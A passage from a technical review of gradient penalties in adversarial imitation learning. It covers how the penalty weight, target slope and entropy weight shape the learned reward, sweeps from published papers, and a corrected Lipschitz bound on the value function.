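With larger policy steps, this drift becomes an oscillation. Suppose that in every round the critic reaches its optimum and the policy then becomes fully soft-optimal. At λ = 10 and τ = 1, both settle almost immediately. At λ = 0.01, the gap of 21 makes the policy choose action 1 practically always, which is too often, so the next critic has a gap of −6. The policy then nearly always chooses action 0, the next critic has a gap of 46, and the gap keeps alternating between 46 and −6.

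Short critic training can hide the effect of a weak penalty. If the critic starts at g = 1 and takes five plain gradient steps of size 0.05, the gap under the weak penalty reaches only 1.10, far below its optimum of 21. A strong penalty can make training diverge, because plain gradient steps on this critic are unstable if the step size exceeds 1/λ. That limit is 0.1 at λ = 10 and 0.005 at λ = 200, although optimisers such as Adam, which adapt their step sizes, behave differently.

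### Where the reward settles

The final values are found by solving the equations for the critic's best gap, g, and the soft-optimal policy, p = 1/(1 + e^(−g/τ)), together. The expert and the learner have the same entropy weight τ here, so the true gap is 2.197 at τ = 1 and 0.879 at τ = 0.4.

| Penalty | τ | λ | Learned gap | Policy's probability of action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 1 | 10 | 1.008 | 0.733 |
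| One-sided | 1 | 1 | 1.077 | 0.746 |
| One-sided | 1 | 0.1 | 1.450 | 0.810 |
| One-sided | 1 | 0.01 | 1.994 | 0.880 |
| One-sided | 0.4 | any | 0.879 | 0.900 |
| Two-sided | 0.4 | 10 | 0.999 | 0.924 |
| Two-sided | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.889 | 0.902 |
| Zero-centred | 1 | 10 | 0.020 | 0.505 |
| Zero-centred | 1 | 0.01 | 1.842 | 0.863 |

At τ = 1, the true gap exceeds the limit of 1, so a weaker one-sided penalty lets the learned gap g come closer to the true gap. The policy's remaining error, 0.9 − p = 2λ(g − 1), vanishes as λ goes to zero. Raising λ above 10 changes almost nothing, since g can fall only from 1.008 to 1. A one-sided penalty that is "too strong" therefore only makes the constraint hold exactly, and the flatness of the reward comes from k and τ.

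At τ = 0.4, the true gap is within the Lipschitz limit. The one-sided penalty is zero there, so the true gap is the game's solution at every λ. The two-sided penalty at λ = 10 pulls the slope towards 1 and raises the gap to 0.999. The policy then chooses action 1 more often than the expert does, which makes it too predictable. When the Lipschitz limit binds, the policy is too random instead.

This two-sided solution is only a local optimum for the critic. At p = 0.924 the critic's gap between expert and policy is −0.024, so it scores the policy above the expert. Flipping the sign of g would make the gap +0.024. But a critic that moves by gradient steps stays where it is, because to gain 0.048 it would have to pass through g = 0, where the penalty is 10. A critic that found its global optimum in each round would flip as soon as p passed 0.9, and the policy would hover around the right probability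 while the reward kept changing direction.

The zero-centred penalty is λg², so the best gap is (0.9 − p)/(2λ). At λ = 10 the reward nearly vanishes, and the policy acts almost at random. At λ = 0.01 the same penalty works tolerably well. The effect of λ therefore depends on the penalty target k, and a value that suits k = 1 may be far too large for k = 0.

### Five demonstrations instead of exact probabilities

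All these results assume that the critic knows the expert's probabilities exactly. Real demonstrations are a sample. If there are only five, the chance that all of them show action 1 is 59%, and the data then describe an expert who never does anything else. With the one-sided penalty and τ = 0.4, the game now has these solutions:

| λ | Learned gap (true: 0.879) | Policy's probability of action 1 (true: 0.9) |
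|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.004 | 0.925 |
| 0.01 | 1.70 | 0.986 |
| 0.001 | 2.36 | 0.997 |

The weak penalty is now the worse choice, because it lets the critic fit chance patterns in the sample. Which penalty is worse also depends on the entropy weight τ. At τ = 1, the strong penalty flattens the reward so much that the policy reaches only 0.734, while the weak penalty at λ = 0.01 comes closer to the truth, at 0.958.

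With continuous actions, an overfitted critic has narrow peaks at the recorded samples. Suppose the expert's steering varies slightly from moment to moment, and the only recorded angle is 0, although 0.1 would have been just as typical. If the policy currently steers at 0.1, the best critic scores the recorded angle higher by 0.1005 at λ = 10 and by 0.6 at the weaker penalty of λ = 0.01. A soft-optimal policy with τ = 0.1 choosing between the two angles would pick the recorded one 73% of the time at λ = 10 and 99.8% of the time at λ = 0.01, even though the expert's behavior doesn't favor either.

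Networks can easily find differences between the expert's data and the policy's. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) tested this on a simulated walking task, using a classifier as the discriminator. It paused the policy after substantial training and retrained the discriminator on data from the expert and the policy. The discriminator very quickly learned to separate the two perfectly. The problem is often milder in normal training, and the paper suggests this may be because the policy keeps changing.

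Where the penalty is applied also matters. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) notes that a nearly optimal discriminator can have zero gradient at every training point and still be extremely steep between them. A penalty on the training points alone would not reflect those slopes, so the paper applies a zero-centred penalty along paths between samples. It describes λ as controlling a trade-off, with full discriminative power at λ = 0 and none as λ goes to infinity.

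Enforcing the constraint well doesn't fully prevent overfitting, because a 1-Lipschitz function can still have a small cone-shaped peak at every demonstration. When the penalised critic of Gulrajani and colleagues overfitted its 1,000 handwritten training digits, its gap slowly rose on those images and fell on held-out ones, so the generator appeared to be getting worse when judged by the training gap alone.

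The symptoms of a badly chosen penalty therefore have different causes, and different measurements tell them apart.

| Error | How to detect it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong distance | The critic's gap differs from the exact transport cost between the same samples | A larger λ, or dividing the gap by the average gradient norm |
| Wrong scale | The gradient norm is far above k, or drifts during training | A larger λ |
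| Overfitting | The gap is larger on the training demonstrations than on held-out ones | More demonstrations, a larger λ, or a smaller k/τ |
| Excessive flatness | The policy stays more random than the expert while the gradient norm sits at its limit | A larger k or a smaller τ |

An overfitted critic needs a stronger penalty, and one that is too flat needs a weaker penalty. Held-out demonstrations help to choose between these changes, which is a reason to keep some back even when few are available.

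### What image generation found

Most of the early evidence on λ comes from image generators. Petzka and colleagues compare the two penalties in their Proposition 3. Let L₁ be the lowest loss that a critic can reach with the one-sided penalty and L₂ the lowest with the two-sided penalty. Then

L₁ ≤ L₂ ≤ L₁ + λ

The first inequality holds because the two-sided penalty is never smaller than the one-sided penalty. The second holds because the penalties differ only where the gradient norm is between 0 and 1, and the difference there is at most λ. Milne and Nachman note that bounds like this extend their results for the one-sided penalty to the two-sided one. At λ = 10, however, the margin is 10, which is too wide to be very informative about a distance of 0.4.

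The proposition compares losses, but two penalties with equal losses may still produce different learned rewards. In the two-action example, L₁ and L₂ are equal for every policy because a critic with slope 1 or more is optimal under both. At τ = 0.4 and λ = 10, however, the learned gaps are 0.879 and 0.999.

Petzka and colleagues also trained generators on CIFAR-10 at five penalty weights. The table gives the best Inception score reached during training. This score measures image quality and variety, and higher is better.

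| λ | Two-sided | One-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.781 | 8.017 |
| 5 | 7.817 | 7.859 |
| 10 | 7.840 | 7.989 |
| 100 | 7.548 | 7.815 |
| 200 | 7.472 | 7.721 |

The two-sided score hardly changes between λ = 0.1 and λ = 10, and both scores fall at 100 and 200. Petzka and colleagues conclude that results depend much less on λ with the one-sided penalty. The table supports this only modestly, since the best and worst scores differ by 0.37 for the two-sided penalty and 0.30 for the one-sided. The reported spreads, around 0.1, come from different sets of generated images, so they don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

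The evidence from their toy data is stronger. On a spiral-shaped data set, the two-sided penalty at λ = 10 produced neither a good critic nor a good generator, while λ = 1 stabilised training. The one-sided penalty worked at λ = 10 and at much higher values. At λ = 5, the two-sided critic's gap oscillated heavily around zero, whereas the one-sided gap stayed slightly positive and shrank smoothly. A gap below zero means the critic does worse than a constant function, as happens in the two-action example at τ = 0.4. The cause is probably the same in both cases. When the distributions nearly match, the two-sided penalty still pushes the slope towards 1, but the data no longer determine its direction.

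On CIFAR-10, Petzka and colleagues recorded which slopes caused the penalty. At λ = 5, slopes below 1 contributed almost nothing to it, so the two-sided penalty acted much like the one-sided one in the range where it performed well.

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018) tested nine weights, from 0.001 to 10, for a zero-centred penalty on the gradient at real images. Weights above 0.5 made training stable, but image quality fell as the penalty grew stronger.

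Since an image generator uses each critic only briefly, these scores help show when training breaks down, but they can't be used to find the λ that gives the best reward.

### Sweeps in imitation learning

Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2022), in *Lipschitzness is all you need to tame off-policy generative adversarial imitation learning*, measured how well the constraint holds and how well the policy performs. Their method learns from stored past experience and uses a GAIL-style classifier, so its score does not estimate a Wasserstein distance. They applied the one-sided penalty with k = 1 at interpolated points on simulated robot tasks, and tried λ values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10.

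Their measure of constraint satisfaction at a state-action pair is

exp( −max(0, ‖∇D‖ − 1)² )

This measure equals 1 when the gradient norm is at most 1, and falls to 0.91 at a norm of 1.3, 0.37 at 2 and 0.02 at 3. At the pairs the policy visited, it was 1 on every task with a penalty weight of λ = 10, 1 or close to 1 with λ = 1, and mostly near 0 with λ = 0.001. Larger weights gave higher values on every task.

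Returns were also higher where the constraint was better satisfied. Blondé and colleagues conclude that satisfying the constraint is a strong predictor of good imitation. The results support this, but λ affects both satisfaction and return, so the sweep can't separate the effect of a slope below 1 from other effects of regularisation. The best weight was also the largest they tried, so the sweep doesn't show where a penalty becomes too strong. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) makes the more general criticism that Blondé and colleagues compare regularisers with all other hyperparameters kept at a single setting.

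Their measure also describes the discriminator D, not the policy's reward, which is −log(1 − D). The slope of the reward is the slope of D divided by 1 − D, so the reward is twice as steep as D at D = 0.5 and ten times as steep at D = 0.9. D can therefore satisfy the constraint perfectly at k = 1 without the reward being 1-Lipschitz.

A penalty with a large λ can also be weak in practice if it is applied at the wrong points. Blondé and colleagues kept λ = 10 but moved the penalty from interpolated points to random points around the expert's samples, and then around the policy's. Satisfaction of the gradient constraint along the policy's path dropped from nearly 1 to between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on the task. The noise used to generate the random points had a variance of 10, while observations were limited to the range from −5 to 5, so many of the penalised points were probably far from the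 policy's path. Interpolated points move closer together as the policy approaches the expert, which keeps the penalty in the region the policy is moving towards.

The effect of the penalty weight λ also depends on the target k. With k = 1, smaller weights gave worse results. With k = 0, smaller weights gave better results, and the method performed poorly unless λ was very small. The two-action example has the same pattern, with p = 0.505 at λ = 10 and 0.863 at λ = 0.01. A zero target penalizes every difference in reward, including the ones that the policy needs.

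Other work succeeds with a target gradient norm of zero and large penalty weights. *AMP* (2021), a method for animating physically simulated characters from motion clips, penalises any non-zero gradient, but only at the demonstrations. *AMP* argues that if the discriminator has a non-zero gradient at the real data, the policy overshoots and oscillates. The argument comes from image generation, but an imitating policy can also overshoot if the reward keeps rising beyond the expert's behaviour.

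*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) compared this penalty with the Wasserstein GAN penalty on a simulated humanoid, using weights of 0, 1, 5, 10 and 15 and five random seeds. Both worked best at a weight of 10, and the Wasserstein version performed best overall. These results are compatible with the poor results at k = 0 because the penalties act in different places. A zero target at the demonstrations flattens the tops of the peaks without constraining the slopes leading up to them. At interpolated points, which is apparently where Blondé and colleagues applied it, the same target flattens those slopes too.

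### Collisions and the edge of the road

In one traffic simulator, gradient penalties helped a simple discriminator but harmed a better one. *DecompGAIL* (Guo, Wu et al., 2025) trained simulated road users to move like those in recorded traffic. Its baseline, PS-GAIL, uses one shared discriminator that scores each vehicle together with everything around it, so a careful driver can receive a low reward because two neighbours collide. DecompGAIL avoids this by scoring each vehicle's relation to the map and to each neighbour separately.

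They added three penalties to both methods, each with weight 1: the standard penalty at interpolated points, and zero-centred penalties at expert samples (R1) or policy samples (R2). The scores compare simulated with recorded traffic, and higher is better.

| Method | Overall realism | Collisions | Leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS-GAIL | 0.7674 | 0.9494 | 0.9464 |
| PS-GAIL, interpolated points | 0.7723 | 0.9538 | 0.9322 |
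| PS-GAIL, R1 | 0.7776 | 0.9704 | 0.9370 |
| PS-GAIL, R2 | 0.7706 | 0.9484 | 0.9258 |
| DecompGAIL | 0.7889 | 0.9837 | 0.9529 |
| DecompGAIL, interpolated points | 0.7865 | 0.9796 | 0.9441 |
| DecompGAIL, R1 | 0.7861 | 0.9734 | 0.9493 |
| DecompGAIL, R2 | 0.7840 | 0.9743 | 0.9469 |

All three penalties raised the baseline's overall realism and lowered DecompGAIL's. The losses are small, but so are the differences between these methods' scores. Adversarial training without a penalty raised the model's score by 0.0053 from 0.7836, and adding a penalty cancelled between 45% and 92% of that gain.

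Guo and colleagues explain that collisions and road departures depend on sharp boundaries, which a smooth discriminator cannot represent. The road scores fit this explanation, since every penalty lowered them in both methods, even where overall realism improved. The collision scores fit it less well, because two of the three penalties raised them for the baseline. There the penalties may have helped more by damping the misleading signals from neighbouring vehicles. The scores measure how the trained vehicles behave, so they don't directly test whether the discriminator recognises a collision. The comparison also covers only one penalty weight.

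The mathematical part of the explanation is sound. Suppose the true reward is 0 on the road and −1 off it. If one car is 5 cm inside the edge and another is 5 cm outside, their rewards differ by 1 over 0.1 metres, which is a slope of 10 per metre. If each car is 1 cm from the edge, the slope is 50 per metre. The slope grows without limit as the cars get closer to the edge, so a reward with a jump is not k-Lipschitz for any finite k.

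A 1-Lipschitz critic can give the two cars values that differ by at most 0.1. Its closest match to the jump is a ramp one metre wide, which gives the car inside the edge −0.45 and the car outside −0.55. At τ = 0.1, a one-step soft-optimal policy choosing between these positions would stay on the road 73% of the time, compared with 99.995% under the true reward. Raising k to 10 narrows the ramp to 10 cm, but every continuous function is wrong by about half the jump on at least one side of the edge, at points close enough to it.

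Policies trained on such a ramp may still drive safely, since the falling reward trains them to keep their distance from the edge. But the ramp also penalizes legal driving near the edge, for instance in a narrow lane or while parking.

Removing the penalty makes the ramp much steeper but does not produce a true jump, because ordinary neural networks are continuous too. Changing the inputs is a more direct solution. If the critic also receives a number that is 1 on the road and 0 off it, two cars on opposite sides of the edge are always at least 1 apart in its input space. A 1-Lipschitz critic can then give them rewards that differ by 1. This works only for boundaries that the designer knows in advance, and it builds part of what the critic is supposed to learn into the distance.

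### Tuning λ, k, input scale and τ together

The weight of 10 that Gulrajani and colleagues chose for images is still common in imitation learning. For example, *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) lists it as a setting for the HyPE algorithm. But the effect of this weight depends on the units of the critic's inputs and on the entropy weight.

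Suppose someone multiplies all inputs by s. Every gradient with respect to the inputs is then divided by s. To keep the game exactly the same, k must become k/s and λ must become s²λ, since

s²λ( ‖∇f‖/s − k/s )² = λ( ‖∇f‖ − k )²

Switching from metres to decimetres, for example, makes s = 10. Keeping k = 1 and λ = 10 then has the same effect as choosing k = 10 and λ = 0.1 in metres.

The entropy weight has a similar rule. Because the policy depends only on r/τ, changing τ to cτ leaves it the same if k becomes ck and λ becomes λ/c. The two-action example confirms it, because its equilibrium condition is

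g/τ = k/τ + (0.9 − p)/(2λτ)

and contains only k/τ and λτ. With L as a typical distance between inputs, the four settings reduce to two numbers:

- kL/τ sets how sharply the policy can distinguish between behaviours when the constraint holds.
- λτ/L² sets how firmly the penalty enforces the constraint.

Halving τ therefore doubles the sharpness that the limit allows and halves the effective strength of the penalty. Keeping that strength the same requires doubling λ as well.

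These rules hold exactly for the game but only approximately for training, because a network's initial weights and learning rate don't rescale with its inputs. They also assume every input changes by the same factor. Normalising with running statistics breaks that assumption and keeps changing the effective k and λ while the critic learns. That may be one reason Blondé and colleagues found that normalising the discriminator's state inputs this way mostly hurt performance.

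*Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (2021) describes the same balance between k and τ in a method without an adversarial game. It learns an energy for each action and generates actions by following the energy's gradient while adding random noise. A one-sided penalty limits the largest entry of the gradient to M. The noise has little effect if M is too large and overwhelms the gradient if M is too small. M = 1 worked well in the paper's experiments, but the right value depends on the amount of noise.

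It makes sense to fix the input scale first and then choose k/τ from the expert's strongest preference between actions. In a one-step problem, an expert who prefers one action to another by 99 to 1 requires a reward gap of 4.6τ. If the two actions are 1 unit apart and k = 1, τ can be at most 0.22. λ can then increase until the gradient norm along the policy's path stays near or below k. With a two-sided penalty, a critic that scores the policy above the expert suggests that λ is too high.

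## How the reward's slope carries into the value function and the policy

The settings k, λ and τ control how steep the learned reward can be and how strongly the policy responds to it. In a task with many steps, though, the policy responds to Q, which adds up future rewards. Q can be a hundred times steeper than the reward, and the gradient penalty does not directly limit Q's slope.

### From a reward peak to an action

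Blondé and colleagues point out that an imitating policy, unlike an image generator, receives the reward's values but not its gradient. Many algorithms use these values to train another network that estimates Q. Reinforcement-learning papers also call this network a critic, but here it is called the Q network. The method of Blondé and colleagues builds on DDPG, an algorithm with a deterministic policy a = μ(s). DDPG shifts each action in the direction that increases the Q network's output, so the policy follows the gradient of Q.

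The Q network learns by bootstrapping, which means that its training target includes its own estimate for the next step:

r(s,a) + γQ(s′, μ(s′))

Suppose an overfitted reward is 1 at the expert's steering angle of 0 and falls linearly to 0 within 0.01 on either side, a slope of 100. If later rewards don't depend on this action, Q has the same peak. A policy that steers at 0.02 gets zero gradient, so it doesn't move towards the expert. At 0.005 the gradient has size 100, so a step with learning rate 0.001 moves the angle by 0.1, far past the peak. With the 1-Lipschitz reward −|a|, where a is the steering angle, the same learning rate moves the angle by 0.001 towards the expert from either starting point.

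A peak in the value at one state also creates a peak in the value of actions at the previous step, because the target for that step includes γ times the value of the next state. If changing the earlier action moves the agent's next position by twice the change in the action, the earlier peak is half as wide. With γ = 0.99, a slope of 100 then becomes 0.99 × 2 × 100 = 198.

Blondé and colleagues describe this as overfitting that cascades from the reward to Q and then to the policy. They argue that, unlike bootstrapping, summing rewards over whole sampled trajectories softens the effect, because one peak is a small part of a long sum. The exact Q is the same under both methods, so their argument can only be about how the estimate behaves during training. The argument fits their experiments, in which the penalty mattered much more with bootstrapping than without.

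Another way to smooth Q is to add random noise to the next action μ(s′) in the target. Blondé and colleagues argue that this amounts to penalizing Q's gradient with respect to the action, but I think the analogy is loose. Their derivation adds noise to the input of the function being trained, whereas here the noise enters only the target, where it averages the next step's Q over nearby actions. It doesn't smooth the immediate reward r(s,a), so a peak in that reward still appears in Q at full height. This may explain why they found this smoothing insufficient without a penalty on the reward network.

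### A bound on the slope of Q

Blondé and colleagues try to calculate how steep Q can be when the reward is δ-Lipschitz. They assume deterministic dynamics s′ = f(s,a) and a deterministic policy μ, both differentiable. A is the largest norm of f's matrix of derivatives, so a small change in the state and action changes the next state by at most A times as much. B is the same for the policy. Their Theorem 2 covers episodes of finite length. With n steps left, it gives the bound

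δ √( (1 − (γ²C)ⁿ) / (1 − γ²C) ), where C = A² max(1, B²)

Corollary 1 lets n go to infinity. If γ²C is below 1, Q is supposed to have a slope of at most

δ / √(1 − γ²C)

The proof contains an error. The gradient of Q is a discounted sum of the gradients of future rewards, and the proof bounds the squared norm of this sum by the sum of the squared norms, citing the triangle inequality. This bound fails in general. For example, the sum of two identical unit vectors has squared norm 4, but their squared norms add up to 2.

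A very simple environment breaks the theorem. Let the state never change, so s′ = s, let the reward be δs, and let the policy always take the same action. Then A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. At γ = 0.99 the corollary limits the slope of Q to about 7.1δ. But the agent collects δs at every step for ever, so

Q = δs(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 100δs

and the true slope is 100δ, about fourteen times the stated limit.

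The same error occurs in Lemma 1, which concerns a single future reward. If s′ = s as before, the policy copies the state, μ(s) = s, and the reward is δ(s + a)/√2, then the next step's reward is √2 δs. Its slope is about 1.41δ, which exceeds the lemma's bound of δ.

### The repaired bound

The repair is to track, one step at a time, the effect of changing the current state and action by a small total amount e.

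1. The next state changes by at most Ae.
2. The next action changes by at most B times as much, or ABe.
3. Together, the next state-action pair changes by at most A√(1 + B²) e, by Pythagoras.

Write C′ = A²(1 + B²), so that each step multiplies the change by at most √C′. After k steps the reward changes by at most δ(√C′)^k e. The ordinary triangle inequality, without squares, then allows the discounted changes to be added:

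slope of Q ≤ δ( 1 + γ√C′ + (γ√C′)² + … ) = δ / (1 − γ√C′)

This requires γ√C′ < 1. In the environment where the state never changes, C′ = 1 and the bound is exactly 100δ.

The counterexamples and this repair are worked out here and do not come from a published correction. An older theorem has the same form, however. Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010), in *On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making*, proved that Q has a slope of at most

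L_r / (1 − γL_p(1 + L_π))

where L_r, L_p and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the reward, the transitions and the policy. Their theorem also covers random transitions and random policies. It has 1 + L_π in place of √(1 + B²) because they add the distances in state and action instead of using Pythagoras. It too gives 100δ in the counterexample.

For an optimal policy, the slope of Q in the state is at most K_R/(1 − γK_T), as Asadi, Misra and Littman showed in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Here K_R is the reward's slope in the state, and K_T is how far the distribution of next states moves, in Wasserstein distance, when the current state moves by one unit. The bound doesn't depend on the policy's own sensitivity because the maximum over actions can't change by more than the value of the action whose value changes most. *DeepMDP* (2019), a paper on learning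 compact models of an environment, has a bound of the same form.

Blondé and colleagues are therefore right qualitatively that a limit on the reward's slope also limits the slope of Q, if disturbances do not grow too fast relative to the discount. They also infer that if the reward varies at a rate of at least δ, Q must vary faster still, which does not follow because the result only bounds Q's slope from above. For example, if the state changes sign at every step, s′ = −s, then a reward of δs is followed by −δs. The two largely cancel, and at γ = 0.99 the slope of Q is only 0.50δ.

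All these theorems concern the exact Q, but the policy uses a network's estimate of it. They also need the reward to be δ-Lipschitz at every point on the agent's path. Blondé and colleagues concede that a penalty on sampled points will probably not achieve this, in which case the bound on Q will not hold everywhere either.

### When small changes compound

Blondé and colleagues call the growth of these changes over time "compounding variations". The repaired bound shows how quickly the changes can grow. The table gives the limit on the slope of Q as a multiple of δ, at γ = 0.99.

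| Growth per step, √C′ | 10 steps left | 100 steps left | 1,000 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 63 | 100 |
| 1.05 | 12 | 1,200 | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1.1 | 15 | 57,000 | 1.2 × 10³⁸ |

The gradient penalty controls only δ, which multiplies every entry. At a growth of 1.1 and 100 steps, the reward would have to be 57,000 times flatter to keep the limit on Q's slope at 1, and it would then barely differ between good and bad behaviour. A designer usually can't make the environment less sensitive, but if the agent plans inside a learned model, the designer can limit that model's slope. When Asadi and colleagues did this for pole balancing and a pendulum, an intermediate limit produced the best policies.

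These entries are upper limits, and the actual slope may be much smaller, but it can also be unbounded. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) gives an example on the interval from −1 to 1, where the cost is |s| and the next state equals the action, clipped to that interval. Suppose the policy is a = 1.1s. An agent that starts at 0 stays there and has zero cost. If it starts at 0.001, its distance from 0 grows by 10% per step, and it reaches the end of the interval after 73 steps. At γ = 0.99, its total discounted cost is about 54. The cost function has a slope of 1, yet the value function's average slope between the two starting points is about 54,000, and it grows without limit as the second point approaches 0.

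In this example, the threshold is a growth factor of 1/γ, or about 1.01, per step. More generally, Wang and colleagues show that the value function is Lipschitz around a starting state if nearby trajectories separate more slowly than the discount shrinks. The guarantee no longer holds if they separate faster. *On the stability of Lipschitz continuous control problems* (2024) has a similar condition for continuous time, where the discount rate must exceed the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. Many ordinary tasks probably violate such conditions. Walking robots are a plausible example, because a slight difference in foot placement can decide whether the robot falls. *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces* (2021) reports that Q is not Lipschitz in many typical domains and proposes a weaker notion of smoothness.

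The repaired bound can also be far too large, because it counts every reaction of the policy as a further disturbance, even though a good controller's reactions cancel disturbances. Suppose the agent moves on a line, s′ = s + a, and the policy is a = −s/2. Then A = √2, B = 0.5 and √C′ = 1.58, so the bound is infinite at γ = 0.99. But the policy halves every displacement at each step, and the slope of its value function V is at most 2.2δ. A bound that treats the dynamics and the policy as one system, as another part of the lemma in *DeepMDP* does, accounts for this cancellation. With the same reward, a policy that has learned to correct its errors may thus have a much smoother value function than an untrained one.

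### From Q to the choice of action

A smooth Q does not guarantee a smooth policy. Suppose that at position s, going right has value s and going left has value −s. Both slopes have magnitude 1, but the best action switches abruptly at s = 0.

Rachelson and Lagoudakis calculate the minimum distance from a given state to such a switch. If the best action's Q-value at that state exceeds the second-best's by Δ, the action remains the best within a distance of Δ/(2L_Q), where L_Q is the Lipschitz constant of Q. For Δ = 1 and L_Q = 100, the guaranteed distance is 0.005. The faulty corollary's limit of 7.1 on L_Q would wrongly extend it to 0.07.

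An entropy bonus makes the policy switch between actions gradually. For a soft-optimal policy, log π = (Q − V)/τ, and *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding* (2024) notes that V has the same Lipschitz constant as Q, L_Q, when the policy's reference distribution is uniform, as with an ordinary entropy bonus. The log-probability of each action therefore changes by at most 2L_Q/τ per unit of state. In the left-right example, the probability of going right has a slope of 1/(2τ) at s = 0, which is 0.5 at τ = 1 and 50 at τ = 0.01. Lowering τ to match a precise expert makes the policy more sensitive to the state, even when the reward and Q stay the same.

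What matters for the choice of action is how Q differs between actions in the same state. Its overall slope can mislead, as two equivalent rewards from the earlier example on the line show, again with γ = 0.9:

| Reward | Slope of reward | Soft-optimal Q, up to a constant | Slope of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5s | 0.5 | 5s + 4.5a | 6.7 |
| 4.5a | 4.5 | 4.5a | 4.5 |

The steeper reward gives the flatter Q. Both rewards produce the same policy, since Q changes by 4.5 per unit of action in each case. But with the flatter reward, the Q network has to learn a large trend across states that doesn't affect any decision, and errors in that trend can hide the smaller differences between actions. This is another reason why limiting the reward's slope does not by itself make reinforcement learning easier.

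### Rewards made from a discriminator's logarithm

A Wasserstein critic's output is the reward, so a k-Lipschitz critic gives δ = k, apart from the excess slope that a finite λ allows. With a classifier, a limit on the slope of D does not carry over to the reward, as the case of −log(1 − D) has already shown. That reward is steepest near D = 1. The slope of log D is the slope of D divided by D, so log D is steepest near 0, and the log-odds reward is steep at both ends. If D has slope 1, the rewards have these slopes:

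| D | log D | −log(1 − D) | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.01 | 101 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 100 | 101 |

Blondé and colleagues use the reward's slope to explain why log D performed poorly in their tests. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the policy's behaviour from the expert's, so D is near 0 at the points the policy visits. There, log D is extremely steep, while −log(1 − D) is about as steep as D. As the policy improves and D rises towards 0.5, the slope of −log(1 − D) rises only to twice that of D.

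This account is reasonable for the region where the policy currently is. But an overconfident discriminator also has D near 1 around the demonstrations, which the policy is moving toward, and −log(1 − D) is steepest there. The sign of the reward could instead explain the poor results. log D is always negative, which can encourage a policy to end episodes early, although Blondé and colleagues adjusted how their method treats the ends of episodes to reduce such effects.

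The unbounded slopes are easy to avoid by applying the gradient penalty to the network's raw output u, before the sigmoid turns it into D. The log-odds reward is u itself. The slope of log D is the slope of u multiplied by 1 − D, and the slope of −log(1 − D) is the slope of u multiplied by D. Since D lies between 0 and 1, all three rewards are k-Lipschitz if u is.

### Robustness to noisy observations

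If a smooth reward leads to a smooth policy, the policy should also cope better with inaccurate sensors. Memarian, Hashemi and colleagues tested this in *Robust Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning via Local Lipschitzness* (2021), using a GAIL-style classifier as the discriminator. For each training sample, they used ten steps of gradient ascent to search for the small change in the state that most changed the discriminator's output, then penalised the size of that output change. Unlike the usual gradient penalty, this one applies around actual samples and ignores how the output varies with the action.

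They support the method with a theorem. If the reward is L-Lipschitz and a condition on the dynamics holds with constant C, the slope of the optimal Q in the state is at most

√N · L / (1 − γC)

where N is the number of state coordinates and γC is below 1. This C is a different quantity from the one in Blondé and colleagues' theorem. The proof adds slopes without squaring them first, so it avoids their error.

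However, this condition excludes even some of the simplest mechanical systems. It compares the effect on a future reward of changing one coordinate now with the effect of changing the same coordinate one step later. Suppose an object has a position and a velocity, and the reward depends only on position. Changing the velocity now changes the next position and therefore the next reward, but changing the velocity at the next step does not affect that reward. The condition then requires a positive number to be at most C times zero, which no C satisfies. The theorem therefore does not cover such systems, though the bounds of Asadi and colleagues and of Rachelson and Lagoudakis can still apply to them.

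Memarian and colleagues trained policies on three simulated robots (the walker, the hopper and the half-cheetah) for 15 million environment steps, then added Gaussian noise to every state coordinate at test time. On all three robots, policies trained with the smoother discriminator performed better under noise than both ordinary GAIL and GAIL trained on noisy observations. Penalising the policy's sensitivity also helped, by a wide margin at high noise levels. When they measured perturbations by the largest change in any coordinate instead of by Euclidean distance, the discriminator penalty brought no improvement on one robot.

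To test the explanation, they also measured how much a policy's action distribution changed when the state moved by a fixed distance. The measure was the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, computed at 3,840 states from 30 trajectories of 128 steps. Policies with smaller changes generally performed better when the noise was about as large as that distance, which supports the link between smoothness and robustness.

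But this measure depends on the policy's randomness as well as its smoothness. For Gaussian policies with a fixed standard deviation σ, it is proportional to the squared shift in the mean action divided by σ². Doubling σ therefore cuts the score to a quarter, even if the mean action reacts to noise just as strongly. A flatter reward tends to make a policy more random, so the added randomness alone could explain a lower score. The returns under noise are better evidence, because extra randomness would not normally raise them.

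## What experiments show about imitation and about the learned reward

The tests of robustness to noise used a classifier as the discriminator, as do most experiments on gradient penalties in imitation learning. Blondé and colleagues, for example, chose a classifier because large comparisons of image generators had found no consistent advantage for the Wasserstein loss. Results from classifiers apply only partly to Wasserstein critics, because a classifier's objective is bounded and it can train without a penalty, whereas the outputs of an unconstrained Wasserstein critic grow without limit.

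Direct evidence about Wasserstein critics comes mainly from three older studies. Xiao and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, each trained such critics and compared them with classifiers on the same data.

| Study | Loss | Limit on the slope | Policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Wasserstein | Penalty on pairs of samples | On-policy |
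| Zhang and colleagues | Wasserstein | Gradient penalty | On-policy |
| Xu and colleagues | Wasserstein and classifier | Gradient penalty | On-policy |
| Blondé and colleagues | Classifier | Gradient penalty, on or off | Mostly off-policy |
| *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* | Classifier | Seven regularisers | Mostly off-policy |

An on-policy method learns only from what the current policy has just done, while an off-policy method also reuses stored experience from earlier policies.

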